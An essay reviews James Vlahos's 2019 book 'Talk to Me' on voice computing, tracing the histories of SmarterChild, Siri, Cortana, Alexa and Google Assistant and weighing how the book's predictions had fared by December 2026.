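# James Vlahos's "Talk to Me" (2019): its argument, its history of voice assistants, its predictions and its reception

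## The book and its argument that speech would become a main way to use computers

*Talk to Me* is a 2019 book by the American journalist James Vlahos, with the subtitle "How Voice Computing Will Transform the Way We Live, Work, and Think". He argues that voice computing, in which people speak to computers and hear them answer, will become a main way of using them. Most of the book concerns voice assistants, programs such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant that take spoken requests and reply aloud. Vlahos also describes how these assistants came about and asks what people stand to gain and lose by talking to machines every day.

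Vlahos writes for Wired and the New York Times. He also had some practical experience. The hosts of DataTalk (2019), a data-science podcast, introduced him as the creator of the Dadbot, a chatbot (a program that converses, usually in text) that relates the life of his late father. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the book in the United States on March 26, 2019. Random House Business published the British paperback, Vlahos's *Talk to Me* (2020), with a different subtitle, "Amazon, Google, Apple and the Race for Voice-Controlled AI". Owners of an Alexa device could ask it to "open the voice computing book" and chat with a version of the author.

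A librarian's notice, *Talk to Me by James Vlahos* (2019), lists the book's three parts as Competition, Innovation and Revolution. Competition covers what Vlahos calls a platform war, in which Amazon, Google and Apple each tried to get their assistant into as many devices as possible before the others did. A platform is a system on which other companies build their products, which gives its owner power over them. This part takes up about a third of the book, according to Theodore Kinni's review in strategy+business, *Conversational computing* (2019). The rest explains the technology, with one chapter on the personalities of assistants and another on attempts to make them hold a real conversation, then covers consequences such as companionship, privacy and the control of information.

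### From a spoken request to a spoken reply

Vlahos told The Verge, in *Writer James Vlahos explains how voice computing will change the way we live* (2019), that answering a spoken request is better thought of as several processes, each of them difficult. A user who says "book me a table for two on Friday" and hears an answer experiences them as a single event.

In speech recognition, the program first turns the sound waves into words. "Two", "to" and "too" sound the same, so it picks the one most likely to follow "table for". In language understanding, it then identifies the request, here a restaurant reservation for two people on a particular day, with the hour missing. In language generation, it produces a reply, such as "What time would you like?", and in speech synthesis it turns that reply into sound.

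A computer needs more than dictionary definitions to handle this. Vlahos told The Verge that it needs some understanding of how people and the world work, if only to recognize that someone who asks for a table on Friday wants a reservation, not furniture. It also needs to remember what was said earlier. In VentureBeat's *The trouble with bots*, Robert Hoffer, an entrepreneur who had built chatbots, gave the example of Alexa, which could report the weather in New York City but lost track of the location when he then asked for good restaurants "there".

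Generation, the step in which an assistant produces its reply, most excited Vlahos. In 2019 people usually wrote an assistant's lines in advance, and the program picked one. Researchers were starting to use neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to compose new lines. From film subtitles and threads on the discussion site Reddit, the networks learned how people tend to reply to one another.

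Errors accumulate because each step works on the output of the one before. If every step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exchange would succeed only about 81% of the time. In *How Voice Computing Will Change Your Life* (2019), an article for Consumer Reports, Vlahos describes an exchange in which one step went wrong. He asked Google Assistant to phone a restaurant near his home and reserve a table for two. The assistant understood him, made the call and got the table, but it mispronounced his name, and the hostess wrote down "Yasmine Bauhaus".

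### SmarterChild

The first chapter opens with SmarterChild, a text-only chatbot that people reached through instant-messaging services, chiefly AOL Instant Messenger, by adding it to their contacts as they would a friend. ActiveBuddy, a company that Hoffer, Timothy Kay and Peter Levitan started in January 2000, released the bot to the public in June 2001. Vlahos reports that it had 9 million users within a year and accounted for an estimated 5 percent of all instant-messaging traffic in the United States.

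SmarterChild ran on tens of thousands of replies that people had written. According to Hsu (2025), in *SmarterChild*, a history for the Computer History Museum, the program matched a typed message against patterns to find key words and stored details such as the user's name. If a word was ambiguous, it asked a question. Someone who wanted to know about Java, for example, had to say whether that meant the coffee, the island or the programming language. The program then answered from a script. The writers included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician, who spent a weekend writing comebacks for users who swore.

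ActiveBuddy's founders had expected people to look up stock prices, weather and sports scores, but the company found that 97 percent of users were chatting for fun, which it filed under "inane chat". Many were teenagers. Hoffer recalls traffic rising at three in the afternoon, when children on the East Coast got home from school, and again at six, when those on the West Coast did. He thinks they were lonely. *Virtual Elves*, an article in the trade magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, mentions millions of "I love you" messages in the logs.

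Figures from the time support the number of users fairly well. In *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*, ActiveBuddy's chief executive, Steve Klein, told InternetNews that the bot had reached 8 million screen names by May 2002, with more than a million users a week. One person can have several screen names, so the number of people was lower. Still, *U.S. In-Home IM Usage Hits 41M* (Woods, 2002) puts the American home audience for instant messaging that May at about 41 million, and a million users a week is a lot for a demonstration program.

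The 5 percent estimate is harder to believe, and is probably several times too high. Klein spoke of "much more than" 4.5 million messages a day. *AOL Launches Enterprise IM* (Callaghan, 2002) cites company officials who said that AOL's messenger alone carried over 1.5 billion a day, and 4.5 million is 0.3 percent of that. AOL's total probably includes messages from outside the United States, so the bot's share of American traffic would be somewhat higher. But 4.5 million would be 5 percent only if all American traffic came to 90 million messages a day. Hoffer repeats the 5 percent and claims hundreds of millions of messages daily, far more than his chief executive reported. Even the billion queries a month that a later investor credited to the bot at its height would be roughly 2 percent of AOL's volume.

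ActiveBuddy withdrew SmarterChild from AOL's messenger in the summer of 2002, at the height of its success. Klein said the company was in the business of selling software for building bots, but having 8 million users had given it a publisher's responsibilities, and staff had to monitor what the bot was doing. SmarterChild was also attracting more users than the bots ActiveBuddy made for paying clients, including one for an Austin Powers film. Hoffer blames the investors, who he says put in too little money, took control of the board after the dot-com crash and wanted revenue too soon. He also faults Microsoft, which eventually bought the company, for treating SmarterChild as a demonstration to help sell customer-service bots to businesses. Both accounts are consistent with SmarterChild having a large audience but no good way to charge it.

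Vlahos concludes from the story of SmarterChild that people wanted to converse with computers well before the technology and the business were ready. Hsu notes that the venture capitalist Shawn Carolan drew much the same lesson and went on to invest in Siri. The story is strong evidence that people wanted conversation but much weaker evidence that they wanted speech, since all of its users were typing. The first lesson Hoffer draws from SmarterChild is that texting is powerful, because text takes up very little data, conveys a lot in a few words and suits the way people already communicate.

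### The argument, step by step

Vlahos makes his case across many pages of reporting, but it comes down to five premises.

1. About once a decade a new way of using computers arrives, and new companies win by it. Mainframes gave way to desktop machines, then came internet search and then the smartphone. The publisher's description of the audiobook of Vlahos's *Talk to Me* promises "a transformation as big as the iPhone".
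2. Speech has become workable. Machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, greatly improved recognition and the other steps. Mobile phones put a microphone and a connection in everyone's pocket, and cloud computing lets distant data centers do the heavy calculation.
3. Speech needs no training. People had to learn to type, click and swipe, but they have talked all their lives.
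4. Any object with a microphone and an internet connection can carry an assistant, because the computing happens elsewhere. Vlahos calls voice "the universal remote to reality".
5. People form attachments to things that talk. They look to an assistant for company in a way they never would to a toaster.

If Vlahos is right, talking to computers is possible, easy and available everywhere, people will enjoy it, and large companies have strong reasons to promote it.

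The once-a-decade pattern is the weakest support for the book's argument, though it gives the book much of its urgency. It rests on a handful of cases and suggests only that something new is due, not what it will be. Someone who fully accepted the pattern could have predicted that virtual-reality headsets would come next. The older machines also survived each change, and people who bought smartphones mostly kept their computers.

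Vlahos grants that last point, since he expects screens to remain. He was less cautious when he told The Verge that the "big opportunity" is for today's phones and computers to fade in importance and for computers "to sort of disappear" into tiny microphones around the room. This is ambient computing, in which the machine is spread through everyday objects and has essentially no screen or keyboard. POTs and PANs' blog post *Talk to Me* reads the book this way, concluding that nobody will need a keyboard or mouse any more and that PC makers are likely to lose most of their market. The five premises give decent support to the claim that speech will join the keyboard and touchscreen as a normal way to use a computer, but rather little to the claim that it will displace them.

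Vlahos also qualifies his argument by calling the technology young. In his Consumer Reports article, which appeared the week the book was published, he says that people were using assistants mostly to set timers, play music and check the weather. Amazon had offered $1 million for a program that could talk coherently and engagingly with people for 20 minutes, and nobody had won it when Kinni wrote his review that autumn. In a passage quoted by strategy+business, the book says that voice could become "so easy to use that it hardly feels like an interface at all", provided that it is "optimally realized". Kinni rightly picked out those last two words. Until an assistant nearly always understands its users, they have to learn which phrasings work, which is a kind of training.

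### A hundred billion devices

To show how far voice could spread, Vlahos cites about 2 billion computers, 5 billion phones and 100 million smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and a built-in assistant, such as the Amazon Echo. He then describes a potential market approaching 100 billion devices.

The machines he lists add up to 7.1 billion, so some 93 billion of the total would have to be other things, such as lamps, ovens, cars, door locks and thermostats. That is about a dozen for every person alive. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that the research firm IoT Analytics expected 21.1 billion such connected objects by the end of 2025 and forecasts a little over 50 billion for 2035. The 2025 figure, for a date more than six years after the book came out, is less than a quarter of what Vlahos's total requires. He was describing a potential and set no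 date for it, so this is not a failed forecast.

Many of those objects are also poorly suited to conversation. Businesses own 45 percent of them, according to IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026). Transforma Insights, another research firm, expects electronic shelf labels, which display prices in shops, to be among the most numerous connected devices by 2035, and people have little reason to talk to them.

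The bigger problem is that a count of devices doesn't measure how much people use them. The 5 billion includes every phone with an assistant, whether or not its owner ever speaks to it. Kinni says he usually keeps the smart speaker on his desk on mute, because he does not quite trust the manufacturer's employees not to listen in, but it would still be counted. To show that speech had become a main way to use computers, one would want to know what share of searches, messages, purchases or working hours involves speaking to a computer.

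### Ease and efficiency

Vlahos told The Verge that personality is key for the companies, "otherwise why do voice at all?" He added that people who want pure efficiency might do better with a phone or a desktop computer, which fits poorly with the promise that speech would make computers easy to use.

The two statements are compatible because something can be easy to learn but slow to use. A child can talk to a speaker before learning to read, but an adult who wants to compare six flights will finish sooner with a screen. Much of the difference in speed comes from the reply. Tobias Dengel, a technology executive who later wrote a book in favor of voice, acknowledges that listening to words takes twice as long as reading them, according to *How Voice Technology Will Alter the Way You Eat, Compute, Travel*, a Hachette Book Group article about his book. A reader can also skim and go back, while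 a listener mostly has to wait. This is why the entrepreneur William Tunstall-Pedoe told Vlahos that "you can't provide ten blue links by voice".

Speaking a request and reading the answer would avoid much of this, but it still requires a screen. Speech at both ends makes most sense for people whose hands or eyes are busy, such as cooks, and for those who find a screen hard to use, including some older people with poor sight. These situations are common, but they are much narrower than "the way we live, work, and think". Outside them, Vlahos's answer to The Verge leaves personality as the main reason to talk to a computer, but personality doesn't require speech, since SmarterChild had plenty of it and its users typed.

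## The history of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and the people who built them

Siri, the earliest of the four assistants that Vlahos follows, first appeared in February 2010 as an iPhone app from a startup of 24 people. The app already had a personality, but it answered only in writing, whether users spoke or typed their requests. Apple bought the company within three months and gave Siri a voice for its relaunch in October 2011, according to a history that HuffPost published in January 2013.

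### From a military project to an iPhone app

Siri came out of SRI International, a non-profit research institute in Menlo Park, California. In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, chose SRI to lead a five-year, $150 million effort to build what Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) calls a "personalized assistant that learns". The agency hoped it would help military commanders cope with too much information and with office chores. About 500 people worked on the program, called CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. If a colleague dropped out of a meeting, CALO could work out from that person's role whether the meeting should go ahead, and if necessary pick a new time, send invitations and find a room. CALO was still too rough for ordinary office computers.

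Adam Cheyer, an SRI engineer, had to combine the work of CALO's 27 teams into one assistant. Dag Kittlaus, a manager at Motorola, had seen a simpler prototype that SRI built for phone companies, and he tried to persuade Motorola to adopt it. When that failed, he quit, and in 2007 he joined SRI as an entrepreneur-in-residence. Tom Gruber, a user experience specialist, completed the founding team. A 1980 law let SRI license its publicly funded software to the new company in return for a stake.

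Siri has military roots, but Cheyer traces the idea back a decade further. He told the podcast *Pioneers of AI* that he and two colleagues built a first version in 1993, when hardly anyone had seen a web browser. He expected that computers all over the world would one day offer services, and that everyone would have an assistant to find and combine them. He then "sat on that idea for 15 years", until the iPhone came out, though CALO gave him technology and colleagues in the meantime.

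The founders called Siri a "do engine" rather than a search engine because it was supposed to carry out tasks, not just return links. Earlier programs had tried to interpret a request by labeling its parts of speech. Siri instead used a model of things in the world, in which a restaurant, for example, has an address, a cuisine, a rating and a price range. When a user said "I want to see a thriller", it recognized "thriller" as a type of film and searched for films. It could draw on 42 web services to answer a question, reserve a table or call a taxi. Cheyer recalls asking for a four-star restaurant in Palo Alto for three people at seven, then saying "make it 8:00 PM", and Siri understood what "it" meant. Hoffer, the creator of SmarterChild, later found that Alexa could not keep track of context in this way.

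### Steve Jobs's calls

Three weeks after the app's release, Kittlaus was expecting a call from an Apple vice president, but the caller was Steve Jobs. *The day Steve Jobs phoned Siri* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012), which draws on a talk by Kittlaus, reports that Jobs invited him over for the next day and they spent three hours in front of the fireplace discussing the future. Jobs thought the startup had found the way to talk to a phone. He didn't much like the name Siri but couldn't come up with a better one.

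As strategy+business retells the book's account, Siri's founders had just raised a second round of money and did not want to sell, but Jobs called Kittlaus on 37 days in a row until they gave in. The Daily Northwestern's *Siri co-founder discusses future of technology* (2012), however, reports that Kittlaus told students that year that Jobs called "about 40 times in the next two weeks", or about three times a day.

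The dates fit the book's account better. Xconomy dates the app's release to February 4, 2010, and the first news of the sale to April 28. HuffPost says the app had been out for barely two months when Apple took over, which means early April. If the first call came three weeks after the release, 37 days later would be about April 3. Kittlaus was telling the story to an audience and may have compressed it.

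Other people involved confirm that the company was reluctant to sell. Norman Winarsky, an SRI executive who helped start Siri, told Big Technology that he had leaned toward staying independent and eventually going public. The risk was that an assistant without deep access to a phone's operating system might not survive on its own. In Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*, Cheyer recalls warning Jobs that the founders had no interest in selling if Apple meant to make Siri "a feature hidden away".

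Apple never disclosed the price it paid for Siri. The book gives a range of $150 million to $200 million, and HuffPost's range goes up to $250 million. Cheyer has since said on *Pioneers of AI* that it was around $200 million, so the top of Vlahos's range is probably right. Cheyer also says he aims for modest prices because one senior executive can approve $200 million, while a billion-dollar deal requires a much bigger discussion in which anyone can object.

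The purchase also kept Siri away from a competitor. In the fall of 2009, the startup had agreed with Verizon, the American phone company, to make Siri a default app on new phones running Google's Android. Verizon had already made commercials when Apple canceled the deal.

### The launch and the complaints

Apple introduced its version of Siri with the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and Jobs died the next day. This version could speak, understand several languages and use the phone's calendar, messages and other tools. But Apple had disconnected it from most of the outside services it had used to carry out tasks, and restaurant reservations did not return until 2012. In *Secrets of Siri*, an article for the Computer History Museum, Weber concludes from interviews with the founders and investors that Apple built only part of what they had in mind.

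Users complained that Siri was slow and misheard them. According to Fortune's *Siri's father comes to her defense* (2012), a former Apple insider claimed that employees were embarrassed by it and that "Steve would have lost his mind over Siri". Kittlaus, who had left Apple three weeks after the launch, completely disagreed. He said nobody launches such a product unless it works more than 90 percent of the time "if you're using it properly".

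In December 2012 the investment bank Piper Jaffray tested Siri and found that it understood 91 percent of queries but answered only 77 percent correctly. This partly explains the quarrel, since Kittlaus's figure is close to the share of queries Siri understood, while users cared about the answers. With his condition, Kittlaus also in effect admitted that users had to learn how to talk to Siri. The startup had known this, and its app showed a screen of sample questions with each query. Apple dropped the samples and advertised Siri with the slogan "Your wish is its command".

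By the end of 2012 Gruber was the only Siri founder left at Apple. Cheyer and Kittlaus started another company, Viv Labs, to pursue the original plan, and sold it to Samsung in 2016.

### Cortana, Alexa and Google Assistant

Microsoft launched Cortana in April 2014. Amazon released the Echo, with Alexa inside, later that year, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. By 2019 Amazon had more than 10,000 people working on Alexa, over 400 times the staff of the startup that Apple bought. Vlahos's idea of a platform war explains why three rich companies with successful products spent so heavily on programs used mostly to set timers. Each had a business that a competitor's assistant could damage.

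Google had the most obvious problem, because it had to build an assistant even though a good one might hurt its main business. It earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them next to search results, and a spoken answer leaves little room for those. An assistant that books a hotel by itself threatens that income even more. The Siri startup had planned to make money from such bookings. Weber explains that a hotel would pay a commission on a completed stay, much more than it would pay for an advertisement that might lead to one.

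Apple's profits come from devices. If the most useful thing on a phone were an assistant that also ran on cheaper phones, fewer people would pay for an iPhone, and the Verizon deal had nearly made that happen. Amazon had no successful phone (its 2014 Fire Phone flopped), so customers reached its store through devices and software that Apple, Google and Microsoft controlled. A speaker in the kitchen let people order directly from Amazon when they ran out of batteries or detergent. Microsoft dominated desktop computers but had largely missed the smartphone, and it could not risk missing the next change as well.

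These fears explain why the companies invested, but they are weaker evidence that users wanted to talk to an assistant, since a company afraid of losing its place will build one whether or not many people have asked for it.

### Talking machines before Siri, and the Alexa Prize

Vlahos also describes much older attempts at talking machines. In 1890 Thomas Edison's company sold dolls that recited nursery rhymes from a small phonograph inside. The dolls broke easily, sold badly and could not recognize speech.

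ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1965, could respond, but only in text. Like SmarterChild decades later, it matched key words to scripted replies, which briefly gave people the illusion of conversing with a person. Weizenbaum later presented ELIZA as a warning against believing too much in machines. In a 2023 study for the online journal Post45, Christopher Grobe, a historian of the arts, shows that Weizenbaum had first hoped to make it useful, with scripts by experts on subjects such as cooking eggs or managing a bank account. People use Alexa in quite similar ways. Grobe also found Siri falling back on a similar method in 2020. When he said he was going to be "giving a talk weather about you", Siri gave him the forecast, and when he moved "weather" to the end of the sentence, it introduced itself.

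Spoken assistants had failed commercially before Siri. Wildfire, a telephone service launched in 1994, placed calls and fetched voicemail. It gave sassy replies and got good reviews, but few people took it up. Portico, a similar service from 1998, shut down within four years. These failures suggest that a likable voice is not enough to sell an assistant, but they don't refute Vlahos, because speech recognition was poor and mobile connections were slow at the time.

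Speech recognition improved largely because of neural networks. Most researchers had lost interest in them for long periods, but a few, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on them. Around 2012, faster computers and much larger collections of training examples made them work well. This history underlies Vlahos's second premise, that speech had finally become practical, which is the best supported of the five.

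Conversation was harder. In 2016 Amazon began the Alexa Prize, a contest that offered $1 million for a chatbot that could hold a 20-minute conversation. University teams put their chatbots on Alexa, where customers talked to them and rated them. The University of Washington's team won the first contest in 2017 with conversations averaging a little over ten minutes. Amazon held the contest five times, the last in 2023, and paid smaller prizes to the best teams, but none won the $1 million. By then chatbots such as ChatGPT had appeared, and Weber credits them with the field's first fluent free-form conversation.

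### How Microsoft's writers created Cortana

Conversation design is the work of writing an assistant's lines and deciding its character. Vlahos describes it most fully for Cortana, in a chapter that Discover magazine excerpted.

Jonathan Foster had wanted to be a Hollywood screenwriter but had only modest success. Vlahos writes in *How Scientists Are Bringing Our AI Assistants to Life* that in 2014 Foster began building a creative team at Microsoft for its unreleased assistant, Cortana. Marcus Ash, a product manager, asked the team who Cortana would be if it were a person.

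Cortana's team started from interviews that Microsoft's researchers had done with human executive assistants, who said that they try to serve cheerfully while making it clear that they are not servants for others to harass. The team's brief, several pages long, therefore called for warmth with some professional distance. Cortana would be "witty, caring, charming, intelligent", with the confidence of someone who had done this work for years.

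The team then gave the character interests outside work. Microsoft already had an artificial intelligence character called Cortana in its Halo video games, and the same actress, Jen Taylor, voiced the assistant. The writers dropped the game character's skimpy costume because it didn't suit an office, but kept the link to science fiction. Their Cortana was a cool nerd who likes *Star Trek* and *E.T.*, celebrates Pi Day and speaks a little Klingon. They then followed the brief when writing individual lines. When Vlahos asked how smart it was, Cortana replied that it would probably beat the average toaster in a math quiz, but couldn't make toast.

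Deborah Harrison, who wrote for Cortana from the beginning, remembers a less orderly start. In Microsoft's *Building personalities for AI*, she says that for quite some time she was the only writer. While writing plain messages about alarms and calendars, she couldn't tell when the assistant should sound apologetic and when confident, because nobody had defined its character. She offered to write down some principles, and these became the foundation of the character. Her account is compatible with Vlahos's if the team later expanded what she had begun. It also shows that even an alarm message needs some sort of character behind it, whether or not it is meant to charm people.

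The writers also made Cortana firmly reject flirtation. It gave every abusive remark the same answer, because varied comebacks would have made abuse more entertaining.

For his study, Grobe interviewed dozens of conversation designers between 2018 and 2022, many of whom had left careers in the arts. He found that people had written almost every line that Siri, Alexa and their competitors spoke, word for word, though the software might fill in a name, the time or a sentence from Wikipedia. Companies avoided computer-written replies because they were erratic and because lawyers worried that the public or a court might treat an assistant as a company spokesperson. Designers have some interest in stressing their own importance, but Vlahos also reports that writers created the characters by hand. This labor is one reason every user got the same Cortana instead of a personal one.

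Not all designers cared as much about character as Foster did. Cathy Pearl, who promoted conversation design at Google, advised both Grobe's readers and her own to aim for clarity and efficiency. In the style she taught, the assistant ends most turns with a short question and, if the possible answers aren't obvious, lists no more than three. This makes the reply easier for the program to handle. It is good design, but it leads people to talk in a way that suits the computer, whereas Vlahos had hoped computers would "do it our way".

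### Why Microsoft wanted people to like Cortana

Cheyer had also put usefulness first. He told Vlahos that early in Siri's development he saw no point in jokes, because all that mattered was giving the most helpful answer. After the launch, he conceded that Siri's human touches delighted users more than any other feature. His colleagues Kittlaus and Harry Saddler, a designer, had already worked out a character with a "dry wit" before the app came out. A user who asked about gyms would read, "Yeah, your grip feels weak."

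Amazon likewise reported that more than half of interactions with Alexa were "nonutilitarian and entertainment-related". Vlahos takes this as a sign that people enjoy Alexa's fun side. But if Amazon counted requests for music as entertainment, the figure has little to do with Alexa's personality.

Microsoft's interest began with focus groups it ran several years before Cortana's launch. Prospective users said they would prefer an approachable assistant to a purely utilitarian one, and the company also found that people readily treat technology as a person. Ash and his colleagues found an example in a study by Ja-Young Sung, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and her colleagues of people who owned a Roomba, a disk-shaped robot vacuum cleaner with no designed personality. Vlahos reports that nearly two-thirds of the owners credited it with intentions, feelings or traits such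 as "crazy". Three listed it as a member of the family, with its name and age. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) concluded that owners who grew close to the robot enjoyed cleaning more.

The group also looked at online forums where owners chatted about their Roombas as if they were pets, and people who do that aren't typical buyers. Still, the study makes it plausible that many users would treat a talking program as some kind of person whatever Microsoft did. But Microsoft didn't necessarily have to write a detailed character, since owners had treated their Roombas like pets without one. Foster argued that people dislike a vague personality, so it was better to choose a definite one.

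Ash gave Vlahos two more reasons, both about data. Cortana could do more with access to a user's calendar, email, location, frequent-flyer numbers and spouse's name, and Microsoft's research indicated that people who liked the character were less likely to think it would misuse this information. An appealing character would also get people to talk to Cortana more often, providing conversations the system needed for training. Harrison was less sure that charm has this effect. She thought people mainly care how well an assistant completes their tasks.

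The first of these reasons is open to an obvious objection, because users can't learn what Microsoft does with their email from Cortana's pleasant manner. Someone deciding whether to grant access should judge the company's handling of data rather than the writing of Cortana's jokes about toasters.

The designers replied that they deceived nobody. "Cortana knows she is an AI, and she's not trying to be human," Foster told Vlahos, and Harrison insisted that users must always know whether they are talking to a person or a device. Vlahos tested this by asking each assistant, "Are you alive?" Cortana said it was "alive-ish". Alexa replied that it was not really alive but could be lively sometimes, and Google Assistant said that he was made of cells and it was made of code. Siri said, "I'm not sure that matters." Only Google Assistant's answer is clear, though probably none of the four would have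 fooled him.

But the reply doesn't address the objection, which is that people will trust a likable machine too much. They can do that while knowing quite well that it is a machine, just as people who name their Roombas don't think there is a person inside. Foster made a similar point about his dog, which he talks to without ever taking it for a human, and whose response he still appreciates, but the assistant, unlike the dog, sends what it hears to Microsoft.

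Foster did worry about this kind of influence, and said Microsoft did not want to create lifelike assistants that were addictive. That fits awkwardly with Ash's hope that personality would make people "engage more than they probably normally would". HuffPost had already imagined a worse case in 2013, in which an assistant suggests a steakhouse to a user with a heart condition because the restaurant has bought advertising. Knowing that the suggestion came from an AI wouldn't help that user much. Cheyer's requirement for any assistant that remembers its users, "transparency and control", comes closer to meeting the objection, since it would let people see and change what the company holds about them.

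## What the book predicted, and what had happened by December 2026

Vlahos was usually more confident about the direction of change than about its speed. The dated forecasts he cites come from other people. The POTs and PANs blog takes from the book only the prediction that voice technology would mature over the following decade, which had more than two years left in December 2026. Many of his predictions also combine two claims, that people would converse with computers and that they would do so aloud. The use of typed chatbots such as ChatGPT supports only the first.

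### Replies that computers write themselves

In 2019 Vlahos presented research on programs that compose their own replies as exciting, but he did not forecast when ordinary assistants would use them. Ordinary assistants now use them, and nothing else in the book has come true as completely.

The change came from large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word in a passage, and they build a reply by repeating that prediction. The networks Vlahos wrote about used much the same idea with far less text and computing power.

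Amazon has rebuilt Alexa with this technology under the name Alexa+. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese report on the service's October launch in Japan, describes a demonstration in which an Amazon manager asked Alexa what she would need for a mountain hike, asked for rainwear recommendations, and told it to put the second one in her cart, which it did. In 2019, Alexa could forget which city a user had asked about by the next question. Companies choose what they demonstrate, so this example shows what Alexa+ can do but not how often it succeeds.

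Apple released its own rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, with the iPhone software iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27*). It can follow multi-step requests and take account of what is on the screen, according to *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI* (Brome, 2026). After a month with a test version, Viticci judged it "a much better Siri" and probably a huge success (2026, *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*).

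The newest voice programs may not follow the four steps Vlahos described, from recognition to synthesis. In *Vox machina*, the writer Robin Sloan says he believes companies train their voice modes as a whole instead of placing a language model between a recognizer and a synthesizer, but acknowledges he could be wrong. If he is right, there are fewer steps where an error can enter and be passed on.

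One advantage of scripts was that a company could read every line its assistant might speak. Amazon and Apple can't do that with replies generated in response to each request.

### Speech in place of keyboards and screens

Vlahos's boldest version of this prediction was that today's phones and computers would become less important because, as he told The Verge, "you just speak and computers do your bidding". In his Consumer Reports article, he also passed on experts' forecast that people might make up to half of all searches by voice by 2022, and a market research firm's forecast that Americans would buy $40 billion of goods through voice assistants that year, up from $2 billion in 2017. To reach $40 billion, sales would have had to grow by more than 80 percent a year.

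Speech has become a normal way to do small things around the house. Amazon (2026) announced in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa and talking to it two to three times more. At the Japanese launch, the company counted nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in Japan over three years. In the past year, Japanese customers had used it more than 2.6 billion times to control lights, air conditioners and other household equipment, and had played over 520 million hours of music on Echo devices. But when an Amazon manager listed what people do with Alexa, she began with alarms, weather and music, which is nearly the same list Vlahos gave in 2019.

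Another Amazon manager, Gianmaria Visconti, complained at the same event that most AI products are for individuals, who have to take out a phone, tap the screen and open an app before they can start. He was arguing for Alexa, but he was also conceding that the screen is still the usual way in. The forecast that half of all searches would move to voice by 2022 was almost certainly far too high. If it had been right, Visconti would have had little reason to complain four years later.

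Amazon keeps adding screens. Of the five devices it announced in October 2026, three have a display: a bedside clock, a picture frame and a 16-inch model for the home. A version of its most expensive speaker now has a camera, so someone can hold up a board game's box and ask for the rules. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) presents three tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229. Siri AI has its own app, where people can look through past conversations. All of these let people speak a request and then look at the answer.

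The closest thing to the ambient computing that Vlahos hoped for is probably Bee, a line of small devices that Amazon (2026) calls "ambient AI". They listen to their owner's conversations and turn them into summaries and to-do lists. One is a wearable, and the other attaches to the back of a phone with a magnet, so its owner still carries a phone. With both devices, the owner mostly talks to other people, not to a computer.

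Better technology may not be enough to change this. Sloan has shown Google's live voice mode to people several times, always to great effect. But he doesn't speak Japanese and still never used it during two weeks in Japan, because asking a stranger to talk into his phone felt awkward. He is only one user, and he says he would love to see the companies' usage statistics. Those would be much better evidence than counts of customers, if they separated spoken requests from typed ones.

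The technology writer M.G. Siegler is more hopeful that AI may at last make voice computing work. He admits that he thought the same in 2011, when he broke the news that Siri would be the main feature of Apple's next iPhone software, and he now compares Apple to the boy who cried wolf. Vlahos's prediction could still come true, but by December 2026 people were using speech alongside keyboards and screens rather than in place of them.

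### The contest for the next platform

Vlahos was right that the large companies would fight over assistants, but he was mostly wrong about which assistants would compete. Microsoft dropped the Cortana app from Windows in 2023 and turned to Copilot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Google announced in 2025 that its chatbot, Gemini, would replace Google Assistant on most phones. Only Siri and Alexa have kept their names, and Apple and Amazon have had to rebuild them.

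OpenAI, whose ChatGPT came out more than three years after the book, forced these changes. According to strategy+business, Vlahos thought voice would disrupt powerful companies and "create new opportunities for upstarts". But OpenAI entered the market with a chatbot that people could use by typing, and it needed neither a smart speaker nor a phone of its own.

Apple still benefits from making the phone, though. Siri's new app starts with Siri but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Viticci expects Siri's chatbot abilities to be a serious threat to OpenAI. Apple can put its assistant in front of everyone with a compatible iPhone, while OpenAI has to persuade them to use ChatGPT instead.

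A similar fight has begun over shopping. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reports that Amazon shut a rival's AI out of its store while promoting its own, which had more than 400 million users in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside shopping agents, programs that shop on a customer's behalf, "still not great, nor more convenient". The figure doesn't show how many users spoke to Alexa, but the dispute is close to what Vlahos described. The entrepreneur Adam Marchick had told him, "You're buying what Amazon tells you to buy," and Vlahos pointed out that when someone asks for AA batteries without naming a brand, the assistant's owner decides which ones to offer first.

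No company had won the contest by December 2026. Vlahos's account of what the companies were competing for has held up better than his list of competitors, and control of a microphone has turned out to be only one of several advantages.

### One answer instead of ten links

Vlahos was firmest about the danger of single answers, which he described as already present. Since a voice assistant can't sensibly read out ten links, it selects one answer and delivers it in a calm, confident voice. The listener may never learn about competing views, the context or whether the source is trustworthy. Vlahos told The Verge that this gives Google "enormous gatekeeper power", and that concentrated control of information is rarely good for democracy.

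Vlahos was more tentative in predicting that the argument would shift from fake news to censorship. In 2019 people worried mainly about false stories spreading among the many pages anyone could find. A company that gives only one answer has to make sure it isn't junk, so he expected it to filter much more strictly. People would then ask why Google should decide what counts as a fact.

Single answers have arrived on screens as well as smart speakers. In WNYC's radio discussion *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a participant says Google's AI search puts a composed answer between users and direct links. Google made this change even though screens have plenty of room for ten links. Vlahos was therefore right that single answers would come, but his explanation was too narrow. He thought the limits of listening would force companies to give one answer, but convenience was a sufficient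 reason.

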